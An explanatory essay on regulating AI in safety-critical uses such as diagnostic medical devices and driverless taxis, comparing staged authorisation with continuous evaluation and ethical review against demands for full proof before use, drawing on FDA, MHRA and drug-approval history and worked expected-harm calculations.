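# Regulating AI in safety-critical uses through continuous evaluation and ethical review

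## What is proposed, and how AI enters medicine and transport now

Software trained on data now marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, estimates how well a heart is pumping, and drives taxis without a human driver. These uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people. Governments had rules for medical devices and road vehicles long before this software existed, and they have mostly extended those rules to cover it. Some regulators and researchers think this approach leaves gaps. They propose introducing AI into such uses gradually, evaluating it for as long as it is in use, and reviewing it on ethical as well as technical grounds.

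That proposal has four parts, and it helps to keep them apart, because people often accept one and reject another.

Before a system is used, someone tests it and a reviewer examines the results. Medical regulators call this premarket evaluation. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts some of it, but they disagree about how much it has to prove.

The next step is staged authorisation. A regulator permits a small, supervised deployment, such as in one hospital department or with a few dozen cars in one district, and widens the permission only when evidence from that deployment meets conditions set beforehand. For a driverless car, the limits are its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car may drive itself.

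Continuous evaluation means systematically measuring how an AI system performs once it is in use. It is called postmarket monitoring in medicine and in-service monitoring in transport. It needs people who can act on a bad result. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical products, has urged buyers of AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Audits are also part of continuous evaluation, though they can happen before release too. An audit is a check of a system or its maker against stated criteria by someone who did not build the system. A company's check of its own work is called an internal audit.

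Ethical review covers who bears the risks, who benefits, who has agreed, and whether the use is justified. A robotaxi with an excellent crash record could still raise a question of consent, because nearby cyclists, unlike its passengers, have not agreed to the risk.

### Why a single approval fits AI badly

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Makers of AI devices, however, expect to keep changing their products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), makers have generally had to file a new submission to change a device already on the market, which is a slow way to handle software updates.

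A model's performance can also change when nobody touches the software. If a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see sicker patients, a model can become less accurate within months. Drift is the general term for such changes over time, whether they come from the data, the users or the system itself.

The same software can perform differently at two hospitals in the same week. Schabacker has warned that a device with excellent premarket results may perform very differently with other patients and clinical routines, according to 康 (2026) in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*. Developers can catch some of these differences through external validation, which means testing a model on people or in places other than those used to develop it, but they cannot test it in every hospital that will buy it.

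Testing can also miss errors that nobody thought to look for. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that developers cannot reliably anticipate many of AI's harms before release, because behaviour may change when users connect a system to other tools or when two AI systems interact. Their argument mainly concerns general-purpose models, and it is weaker for a program that only measures one chamber of the heart. It is stronger for generative AI devices, which are medical devices that generate new text, images or other content and can therefore give different answers to the same input. MedTech Dive notes that this variation makes such devices harder to evaluate and makes it harder to ensure that their performance does not worsen over time.

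In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of image-reading software from premarket review under certain conditions. One of its arguments was that radiologists would readily notice if the software went wrong. The FDA refused in April 2026. It replied that the true answer for a given patient may not be known until the software has already contributed to a misdiagnosis, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. With a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also cited the limits of postmarket monitoring, Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports. This also poses a problem for the staged proposal, since continuous evaluation works only where somebody eventually learns the right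 answer and records it. The matter may not be closed, as *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of device notices, lists a further notice on exempting this kind of software, dated 16 September.

### The older models

None of the four parts is new. Drug regulators have for decades required companies to test new drugs on people in stages. A company first gives a drug to a few dozen people, mostly to learn about safety and dose (Phase 1), then to perhaps a few hundred patients (Phase 2), then to hundreds or thousands in trials that usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment (Phase 3). The regulator decides on general sale only after these trials, and the company must keep reporting side effects afterwards. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, the US Congress added the requirement to prove that a drug works.

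Devices never came fully under that regime. Drugs must complete multi-phase trials, while many devices reach the market with little or no clinical data (Medical Economics, 2026). Most AI devices would therefore face stricter requirements if they had to follow a drug-style sequence. The analogy is also imperfect because an AI system may be updated several times between Phase 3 and sale, while a drug's molecule stays the same.

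Ethical review comes from medical research. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg, ruling on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, wrote a code that made the subject's voluntary consent essential. The United States built a formal system only after the press revealed in 1972 that its Public Health Service had left some 400 Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (do good and limit harm) and justice in who carries the burdens of research. Committees known as institutional review boards apply these principles to individual studies. A company that runs a clinical study of a device needs such a board's approval, according to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. Because the board reviews the study, a device that reaches the market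 without one may never come before a board, and boards normally do not review ordinary use after clearance.

Aircraft certification is the model for technical rigour. The Federal Aviation Administration examines a new design through analysis, ground tests and test flights before it issues a type certificate. It also certifies each aircraft as airworthy, and it can order operators to fix faults that appear in service. The benchmark for failures that would bring down an airliner is on the order of one per billion flight hours. No test programme flies that long, so engineers argue from component failure rates, backup systems and analysis of how faults combine. This is hard to do for a neural network, which has no components with known failure rates in that sense.

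Two tools from aviation and other hazardous industries recur in proposals for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. A safety management system consists of a company's documented procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risks over a product's life.

### How AI enters medicine

US law treats much medical software as a device, but excludes administrative programs and some software that advises doctors while letting them check its reasoning. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest, whatever its actual risk, and stays there until the agency moves it. Makers have three main routes to market. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that 510(k) review is comparative, while premarket approval requires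 an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. The table adds a count of AI devices from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, which is based on the FDA's list as of September 2026.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Clinical evidence | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk; a similar device (the "predicate") is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to the predicate in intended use, technology and, as needed, performance | Sometimes | 1,553 |
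| De Novo | Low to moderate risk; no predicate exists | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls the FDA attaches | Sometimes | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness in their own right, on valid scientific evidence | Always | 21 |

About 96 percent of the 1,614 devices were authorised by comparison with an earlier product. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices. The total is probably an undercount, because the FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The agency cautions in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. Annual authorisations rose from six in 2015 to 335 in 2025, by Mesko's count.

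In September 2022, Caption Health asked the FDA to classify software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood a heart chamber pumps out with each beat. Nothing equivalent was on the market, so the request went through De Novo, and in February 2023 the agency placed the software in class II. Caption's product can now serve as a predicate, so a competitor with equivalent software can use the 510(k) route. The FDA's classification order, Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), lists the conditions for anyone selling this type of device. The maker must test on data independent of the training data, with enough cases from important groups of patients and types of image to estimate accuracy for each. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail, but none of the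 conditions requires evidence that patients fare better.

The same order covers a predetermined change control plan, which is approved in advance and lets a maker update a medical AI device in listed ways without a new application. The maker documents which changes it intends, how it will test each one and what could go wrong, and it must tell users when a change arrives. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. These plans are the agency's main way so far of handling devices that change after approval, but they cover only the changes a maker foresaw.

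A 510(k) submission now averages over 1,000 pages. When the FDA refused the Harrison.ai petition, it said that over several years it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared in one category of image-reading software, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing. This scrutiny is substantial, but it mostly concerns whether the software reads images accurately. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published papers and could link only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. This kind of search misses unpublished work, and a device with no registered trial may still have been carefully tested on stored images. Even so, the gap between 1,357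 devices cleared and three tested on patient outcomes is too wide for missing records to explain much of it.

As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no generative AI device. That month it cleared a chest X-ray detector from DeepHealth built on a foundation model (a large model trained broadly and then adapted to particular tasks), but Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product that locates suspected abnormalities and does not write reports. Generative products are getting closer to authorisation. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI and, as the company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), to software that drafts radiology reports. Regulators are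 still working out how to regulate such devices. The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026, the UK has a National Commission on AI in healthcare, and the EU's AI Act adds its own duties.

### How AI enters road transport

American carmakers self-certify their vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and the law requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply, as the agency restated in Federal Register (2020). The US government issues no type approval before sale, according to the law firm Daeryun Law. NHTSA does most of its work afterwards, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. The European Union, Japan and the UK use type approval, which means an authority must check a vehicle type against technical rules and approve it before the maker can sell it. Many of those rules come from a United Nations forum,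 which has extended them to automated driving.

Federal safety standards assume a human driver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), and there is no standardised way to evaluate the safety of the more automated systems. Under self-certification, a maker can thus certify a driverless car's brakes and seat belts while no federal standard tests how well its software drives. The standards may be a greater obstacle to removing the steering wheel than to automating the driving. A company whose design departs from them can ask for an exemption that lets it build such vehicles for two or three years, under the programme in NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. States have regulated some of what the federal standards leave out, in differing ways, and much of the gradual, city-by-city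 rollout so far has resulted from state permits and the companies' own caution.

Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, and over 400,000 a week across six US metropolitan areas by February 2026. By late March it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. These are the company's own figures, and they measure scale, not safety. The safety comparison is with human drivers, and an estimated 39,345 people died in US traffic crashes in 2024. Industry groups cite that toll as a reason to deploy automated vehicles, while many safety advocates want more testing first.

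Supporters of staged use would allow limited use of AI early, and expand it only as evidence from each stage and ethical review support doing so. Supporters of full proof would keep a system away from patients and public roads until its maker has shown that it is safe, because people injured by a premature release gain nothing from what regulators learn. A third camp would let makers release systems sooner and pay for the harm they cause, because delay also leads to deaths.

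## The case for staged use under continuous evaluation

The argument for staged use starts from what later writers call Collingridge's dilemma, which the British technology scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. Carmakers had built engines and oil companies had built refineries to suit leaded fuel long before governments moved against it.

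Hospital software could follow the same course. A hospital that installs a program to sort incoming patients by urgency can switch it off in the first month and lose little. Five years later, the hospital may have cut the posts of the nurses who used to do the sorting, and newer staff may never have learned how. If the program then turns out to miss heart attacks in younger women, removing it is also dangerous.

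Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would resolve this dilemma. He advised decision-makers to favour choices they could reverse and to look actively for signs that they had chosen wrongly. Staged authorisation follows that advice fairly closely, since regulators learn about a system while their decisions are still easy to reverse.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argued that putting a technology into use amounts to an experiment on society when people have little experience of it, and that regulators should ask whether that experiment is acceptable. He adapted the principles that govern research on human subjects into sixteen conditions for judging this.

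Seven of the conditions limit harm. The experimenters must have no other reasonable way to learn what they need to know. They must monitor the results while respecting privacy, be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and avoid weakening society's resilience. Two more conditions require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities. Four replace signed consent forms, which can't be collected from every pedestrian in a city: the people affected must know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body must approve it. The remaining three require that vulnerable people are protected, that hazards and benefits are shared fairly, and that any harm is reversed or compensated.

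A company could run a carefully measured pilot and still fail many of these conditions. It might try software on patients without their knowledge, or test a product in poor districts but plan to sell it in rich ones. Monitoring and slow expansion would not fix either problem, so the full proposal includes ethical review.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give the following argument.

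1. Tests before release cannot reveal every serious way in which a safety-critical AI system will fail in ordinary use.
2. A small, supervised deployment reveals many of the remaining failures while they can still hurt only a few people.
3. Somebody measures the results, and somebody has the power and the will to restrict or withdraw the system if they are bad.
4. Keeping the system out of use until no serious doubt remains would also cost lives or health, because the system will probably do better than current practice.
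5. The people in the early stages bear their risk on fair terms.

Regulators should therefore permit such a system in stages, evaluate it throughout, and widen its use only when the evidence and an ethical review support doing so.

Whether each premise is true depends on the product, so the argument can justify staged use of a particular system in a particular place. Anyone who applies it to AI in general has to assume that the premises usually hold.

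### What tests before release leave open

Generative AI devices provide the strongest support for Premise 1. Regulators normally check software by running it on a representative sample of inputs and examining the outputs, but a device that accepts anything a patient types has no obvious representative sample. The FDA acknowledged this problem in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's view that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

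The agency is considering two responses, one about how much evidence to demand and one about what kind. To set the amount, it would rate each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A score that estimates heart risk over the coming years would rank low in independence, while a chatbot that sends a patient to the emergency department would rank higher.

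Products will not always stay in one place on this grid. A conversation may begin with general information and become more directive with each reply, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The FDA is also considering a higher rating for some purely informative functions whose users often cannot check the basis of the output, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. If it does, labeling such a product informational would not keep it in the low-risk corner.

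The FDA's approach to evidence borrows from the way doctors are trained. Medical students sit examinations and then practise under supervision, and licensed doctors are re-evaluated periodically. A generative AI device would similarly be tested on benchmarks, which are fixed tests of areas such as clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, with options ranging from running the device on past patients' records to a prospective clinical study, which the FDA says may not always be necessary. The tests would cover the finished product as users will meet it, so a good score for the underlying foundation model would not be enough.

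One option is shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. Van de Poel's conditions rule out exposing people to risk when another reasonable source of knowledge exists. In shadow mode, a hospital can learn how often the software disagrees with its doctors without putting anyone at risk, though it can't learn whether tired doctors will accept a wrong answer or what a frightened patient will do with one. Some of what premise 1 describes as unknowable before release can therefore be learned in a shadow trial, and staged use should start after that trial.

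The comparison with doctors has limits too. Examiners know from long experience what a human candidate who passes can be trusted to do, but they have much less experience with software. A flawed model can also repeat the same mistake on the same day in every hospital that uses it, whereas a poor doctor harms one patient at a time. Lenz raises the more practical difficulty that the discussion paper does not cover how makers should write the design requirements that would determine the pass marks. Without those requirements, examiners have no standard to apply.

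The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to act on it. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Covington also notes that the FDA paper does not link the regions of its risk grid to the agency's three device classes or to specific amounts of testing.

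The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. More than 500 comments arrived, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a news item from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, care providers and device companies all took part.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supported the two axes as a concept. But it complained that neither makers nor reviewers could yet place a device on them consistently, and asked for objective criteria with worked examples. It also wanted fewer thresholds, because it feared that a small change in how a company describes its product would bring a much heavier regulatory burden, leading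 companies to design around the boundaries. It opposed treating software as riskier merely because patients use it directly. The FDA had raised that possibility because patients may be less able to judge an answer.

The Chamber objected to the word "competency" in the medical-training model because a pass might suggest a general ability that the device does not have. It preferred tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The Chamber represents commercial interests, but its objection seems right. Task-specific tests also suit staged use well, because a regulator who knows which tasks a device has passed can limit the first stage to those tasks.

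The comments continue an older disagreement about whether generative AI needs new rules. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby group, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update the routes by which devices reach the market.

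### What a small pilot can catch

Premise 2 is partly a matter of arithmetic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new system will be used a million times. Experts think there is a 90 percent chance that it harms someone in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and a 10 percent chance that it harms someone in 1 of every 100.

If the regulator releases the system at once and never withdraws it, the expected number of harms is

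1,000,000 × (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 90 + 1,000 = 1,090.

Nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. Now suppose that the regulator permits 1,000 uses first, counts the harms, and ends the project for good if there are three or more. If the system is the dangerous version, the pilot will cause about 10 harms, and the chance of seeing only two or fewer is about 0.27 percent. The expected total for the dangerous version is therefore the 10 harms in the pilot plus 0.27 percent of the 9,990 that would follow, or about 37. If the system is the safer version, the pilot will almost always cause no harm or one. The regulator stops it by mistake only about once in 6,500 tries, so it goes on to cause about 100 harms over the full million uses. Weighting the two cases gives

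0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 37 ≈ 94.

A pilot covering a thousandth of the planned uses removes more than nine-tenths of the expected harm, because the two versions behave so differently that 1,000 uses are enough to distinguish them. If a system passes, the chance that it is the dangerous version falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 3,400.

The same pilot is nearly useless when harm is rarer. Suppose the two possible rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, with the same odds as before. Immediate release gives 9 + 10 = 19 expected harms. In a pilot of 1,000 uses, even the worse version causes no harm about nine times in ten, and it reaches three harms in only about one in 6,500 pilots. With the pilot, the expected total is still 19 to the nearest hundredth. A company could truthfully advertise a trial of a thousand uses without an injury, but that result lowers the probability of the worse version only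 from 10 percent to about 9.2 percent.

| Possible harm rates | Pilot | Share of harms recorded | Expected harms, released at once | Expected harms, pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 | 1,000 uses | All | 1,090 | 94 |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 | 1,000 uses | One in five | 1,090 | 767 |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 uses | All | 19 | 19 |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 uses | All | 19 | 9.4 |

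A pilot of 100,000 uses roughly halves the expected harm in the rarer case, but it takes up a tenth of the planned uses. The regulator would also have about an 8 percent chance of scrapping the better version by mistake. The number of uses needed is roughly inversely proportional to the rate of harm, so small pilots are far more informative about frequent misreadings than about fatal crashes.

Incomplete records weaken a pilot as much as rare harms do. In the table's second row, staff record only one harm in five, and the dangerous version passes its pilot about two times in three. The FDA refused the Harrison.ai petition on the grounds that a patient's correct diagnosis may emerge only after a misdiagnosis, which suggests that records of diagnostic errors often have such gaps.

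The arithmetic also bears on the most contentious question in the FDA's discussion paper, which is whether the agency could accept greater uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring, re-evaluation and control of changes afterwards. This resembles staged use, but the safeguards Arnold & Porter describe, such as repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of output, include no limit on the number of patients in the early months.

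Strong monitoring can replace a limit on early use only where harm shows up quickly. Suppose the company in the first example releases the system to everybody, with the million uses spread evenly over a year. Monitoring is perfect, but each harm comes to light three months after it happens. About 250,000 uses go by before anybody can react, and the dangerous version hurts 2,500 people. Even with a prompt shutdown after that, the expected total is about 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2,500 = 340, which is much better than 1,090 and much worse than 94.

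Whether the FDA would make the trade is uncertain. Its guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some open questions about a device's effectiveness, but Lenz, a regulatory specialist at a firm that advises device makers, has found the agency reluctant to allow this in practice.

### Who watches, and who can stop the system

The calculation assumes premise 3. If the regulator acted on a failed pilot only half the time, the expected harm in the first example would rise from 94 to about 590, so most of the benefit depends on institutions that may not exist.

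The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a British advisory body, has tried to design staged authorisations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and devices in the UK, set up the Commission in September 2025. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, found broad but conditional public support, and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It compared its staged authorisations to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

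The comparison with a learner driver is helpful up to a point. A driving instructor can see the road and reach the brake, but a doctor using a diagnostic model often cannot tell whether it has gone wrong. A learner also improves with practice, while a model may stay the same throughout its supervised period, in which case only the regulator learns from it. If the maker later replaces the model, the evidence from that period may no longer apply. Predetermined change control plans solve part of that problem, but they cover only changes the maker has listed in advance.

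The Commission proposed a shared-responsibility model for supervision, in which manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators each have defined duties. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals would state who controls which risk, so that frontline staff are not left to manage all of them after a device arrives, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Early deployments would go to healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a set process for reporting when it worsens. The Commission also wanted to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report suspected problems with medicines and devices.

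Choosing well-prepared hospitals for the first stage is sensible for the patients there, but it weakens the evidence. A large teaching hospital with its own data team will probably catch more errors than a small hospital without one, and its patients may differ too. Success in the first kind of hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in the second. For premise 2 to hold, later stages would have to include ordinary hospitals while use is still limited.

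Regulators most need the government to give them the power to stop a system. The Commission recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. It also identified a gap in how products enter the British market. Many AI products do so as class I devices, the lowest risk class, on the manufacturer's own declaration. The regulator then has limited knowledge of their risks, and some may need outside review before use. A staged pathway would not cover products that bypass it in this way.

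The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). However, it has so far promised only to explore new pathways for staged authorisation (Patient Safety Learning, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026), and developers cannot yet apply for it. The MHRA is to issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026 and begin consulting on how to classify them in 2027. A timetable for all 44 recommendations should follow by spring 2027 (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026).

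The MHRA has opened the third phase of AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, where developers and regulators try out oversight methods together. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that this phase will test ways to monitor and manage AI devices after deployment. Staged use relies on such methods from the first day, and the regulator is still testing them, which is a reason for caution about premise 3.

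People who would have to carry out the plan have mostly welcomed it, with one reservation. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, told the MHRA that the real test will be whether the National Health Service (NHS) has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale it now needs. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company stands to gain if hospitals buy more monitoring, but its staff also see the results every day.

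The division of labour is less settled in the United States, where the FDA has asked in a discussion paper how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share the work of monitoring. An earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in real use showed that this will be hard. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules. A scheme that leaves out either hospitals, which see the patients, or manufacturers, which understand the software, will miss failures.

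### Who benefits, and who goes first

Counting only harms makes never releasing a system look better than staged use, because the total is zero rather than 94. Premise 4 therefore adds a comparison with what happens to people while the system is withheld.

Suppose that in the first example current practice harms 1 patient in 2,000. A million cases would then lead to 500 harms without the new system, 1,090 with immediate release, and about 144 with the pilot, counting the patients who go back to current practice if the system fails. Staged use is clearly the best of the three. But if current practice harms only 1 patient in 20,000, a million cases would lead to 50 harms without the system and 100 with even its safer version. A pilot that records two harms or fewer cannot by itself show whether the system is safer than current practice. Somebody has to measure current practice too, preferably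 in similar patients at the same time.

Lunde's search linked only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices to studies of patient outcomes. This suggests that a new system's benefit is often as unproven as its risk, though supporters sometimes treat the benefit as obvious. Where a system saves money or staff time without improving anybody's health, premise 4 fails, and patients lose little by waiting for better evidence.

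Premise 5 still holds even when everything else goes well. In the example with a current harm rate of 1 in 2,000, each person in the pilot faces a risk of about 1 in 900, roughly double that of ordinary care. People who come later face a risk of about 1 in 7,000, because the pilot has already removed most of the danger. The early patients accept added risk, and others benefit. Medical research involves the same tradeoff, which is why its rules require consent and outside review.

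The British plan deals with some of this. The Commission wants patients to know when their care involves AI, with as much detail as the use warrants, and wants the public to be able to look up safety problems with particular devices. The government has also promised to improve routes to redress for patients who receive poor care, which would partly meet van de Poel's condition on compensation. His condition that people can withdraw is harder to meet, because a patient who learns that software helps to read every scan at the local hospital may have nowhere else to go.

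The FDA's possible trade-off makes this issue more serious, because consent and review boards normally cover studies before release but not ordinary use afterwards. If the agency accepts more uncertainty at release, it moves part of the experiment from people who consented to people who may not know about it.

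## The case for full proof before any use

People who want full proof first object to that shift of risk. They think a maker should have to show that a system is safe and helps people before anyone uses it outside properly run trials. They use "proof" roughly as drug regulators do, to mean convincing evidence from controlled studies rather than certainty.

Advocates of full proof before any use argue partly on moral grounds, since monitoring finds harm only after the system has hurt somebody. They also predict that regulators will struggle to withdraw a product that people already use, and that makers will lose interest in gathering evidence once they can sell it. The history of drug regulation offers a way to check both predictions.

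### Why supporters want approval first

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) is an early and detailed statement of this position. Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are. The agency would leave most algorithms alone, but the most complex and dangerous ones could not be sold until their makers had shown they were safe and effective for their intended use. In a blog post with the same title, Tutt (2016) gave self-driving cars as an example.

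Lawsuits and bad publicity normally push companies to fix dangerous products, but only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to its cause. Tutt expected these pressures to work too slowly for algorithms, whose worst errors may be rare or take years to show.

Tutt relies mainly on historical evidence. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, and sold it without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, before the FDA could track down the remaining bottles. Congress introduced premarket review the next year. Tutt argued that the United States had repeatedly waited for deaths before demanding evidence, and that it could demand evidence for algorithms without waiting for deaths.

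Thalidomide, Tutt's other example, is less straightforward. The FDA held up the American application for a year because the company's claims did not match even its own animal data, and during that year the drug's link to birth defects emerged. The delay spared many American families. But the warning came mainly from countries where the drug was already on sale, so the harm was discovered through use rather than premarket testing. Better trials might have caught it, as Tutt describes the company's trials as "almost comically slipshod".

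Tutt's case gets stronger support from another part of the thalidomide story. The American company had already handed out tens of thousands of doses, because the law let doctors try new drugs on any number of patients if they called it an experiment. Early use that is meant to be limited can reach many people if nobody enforces the limit.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, argues that regulators have the most leverage before a product is sold. A company that cannot sell without permission has a strong incentive to run the studies a regulator asks for. Once the product is on the market, the regulator has to rely on recalls and fines, and rich companies can budget for fines. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that both the FDA's power and its record of using it drop significantly after market entry.

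AI Now thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications, such as a mammography program, much better than the foundation models underneath them, because a reviewer can test a specific claim about a finished application. It also wants makers to prove that their products help, because policymakers have focused on risk and mostly assumed the benefit. It does not take a side on whether AI needs a new agency.

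Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell made a similar complaint in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*. Programmers usually check that new code runs as expected and doesn't slow the rest of the system. The article compares this to checking a drug for contaminants without testing what its active ingredient does.

In recent comments on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI devices, healthcare provider groups argued that technology companies should be responsible for safety and performance. They said those companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Their proposal would put the burden of evidence on makers, as Tutt wanted, but makers could meet it after release as well as before.

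### Early approval of drugs as a test of the argument

Since 1992 the FDA has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before anyone knows whether patients live longer or feel better. Under this "accelerated approval", a company shows an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, and must then run a confirmatory trial to check for those benefits. Accelerated approval is the closest large precedent for releasing a product early and gathering the proof later.

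Many of the confirmatory trials have been late. According to Eglovitch's *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (2023), Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 of them, for approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021, and found that 54 percent had missed their due date. The US health department's inspector general reported a lower figure in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of 278 approvals up to the end of 2021, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those were past their original date, four of them by five to twelve years. The inspector general counted only unfinished trials, while Deshmukh's team also counted those that finished late, which probably explains much of the difference.

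AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer drugs that the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval. At least nine drugs therefore gained regular approval without having shown that benefit. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the agency gives up significant leverage when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to enforce further trials or withdraw the drug.

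Withdrawal was often slow as well. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 approved cancer uses. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 30 of them by August 2024, after a median of 3.8 years on the market. In a separate study of four withdrawn cancer uses, withdrawal came between 1 and 47 months after the first publicised bad result, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). However, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period that Cliff's team studied.

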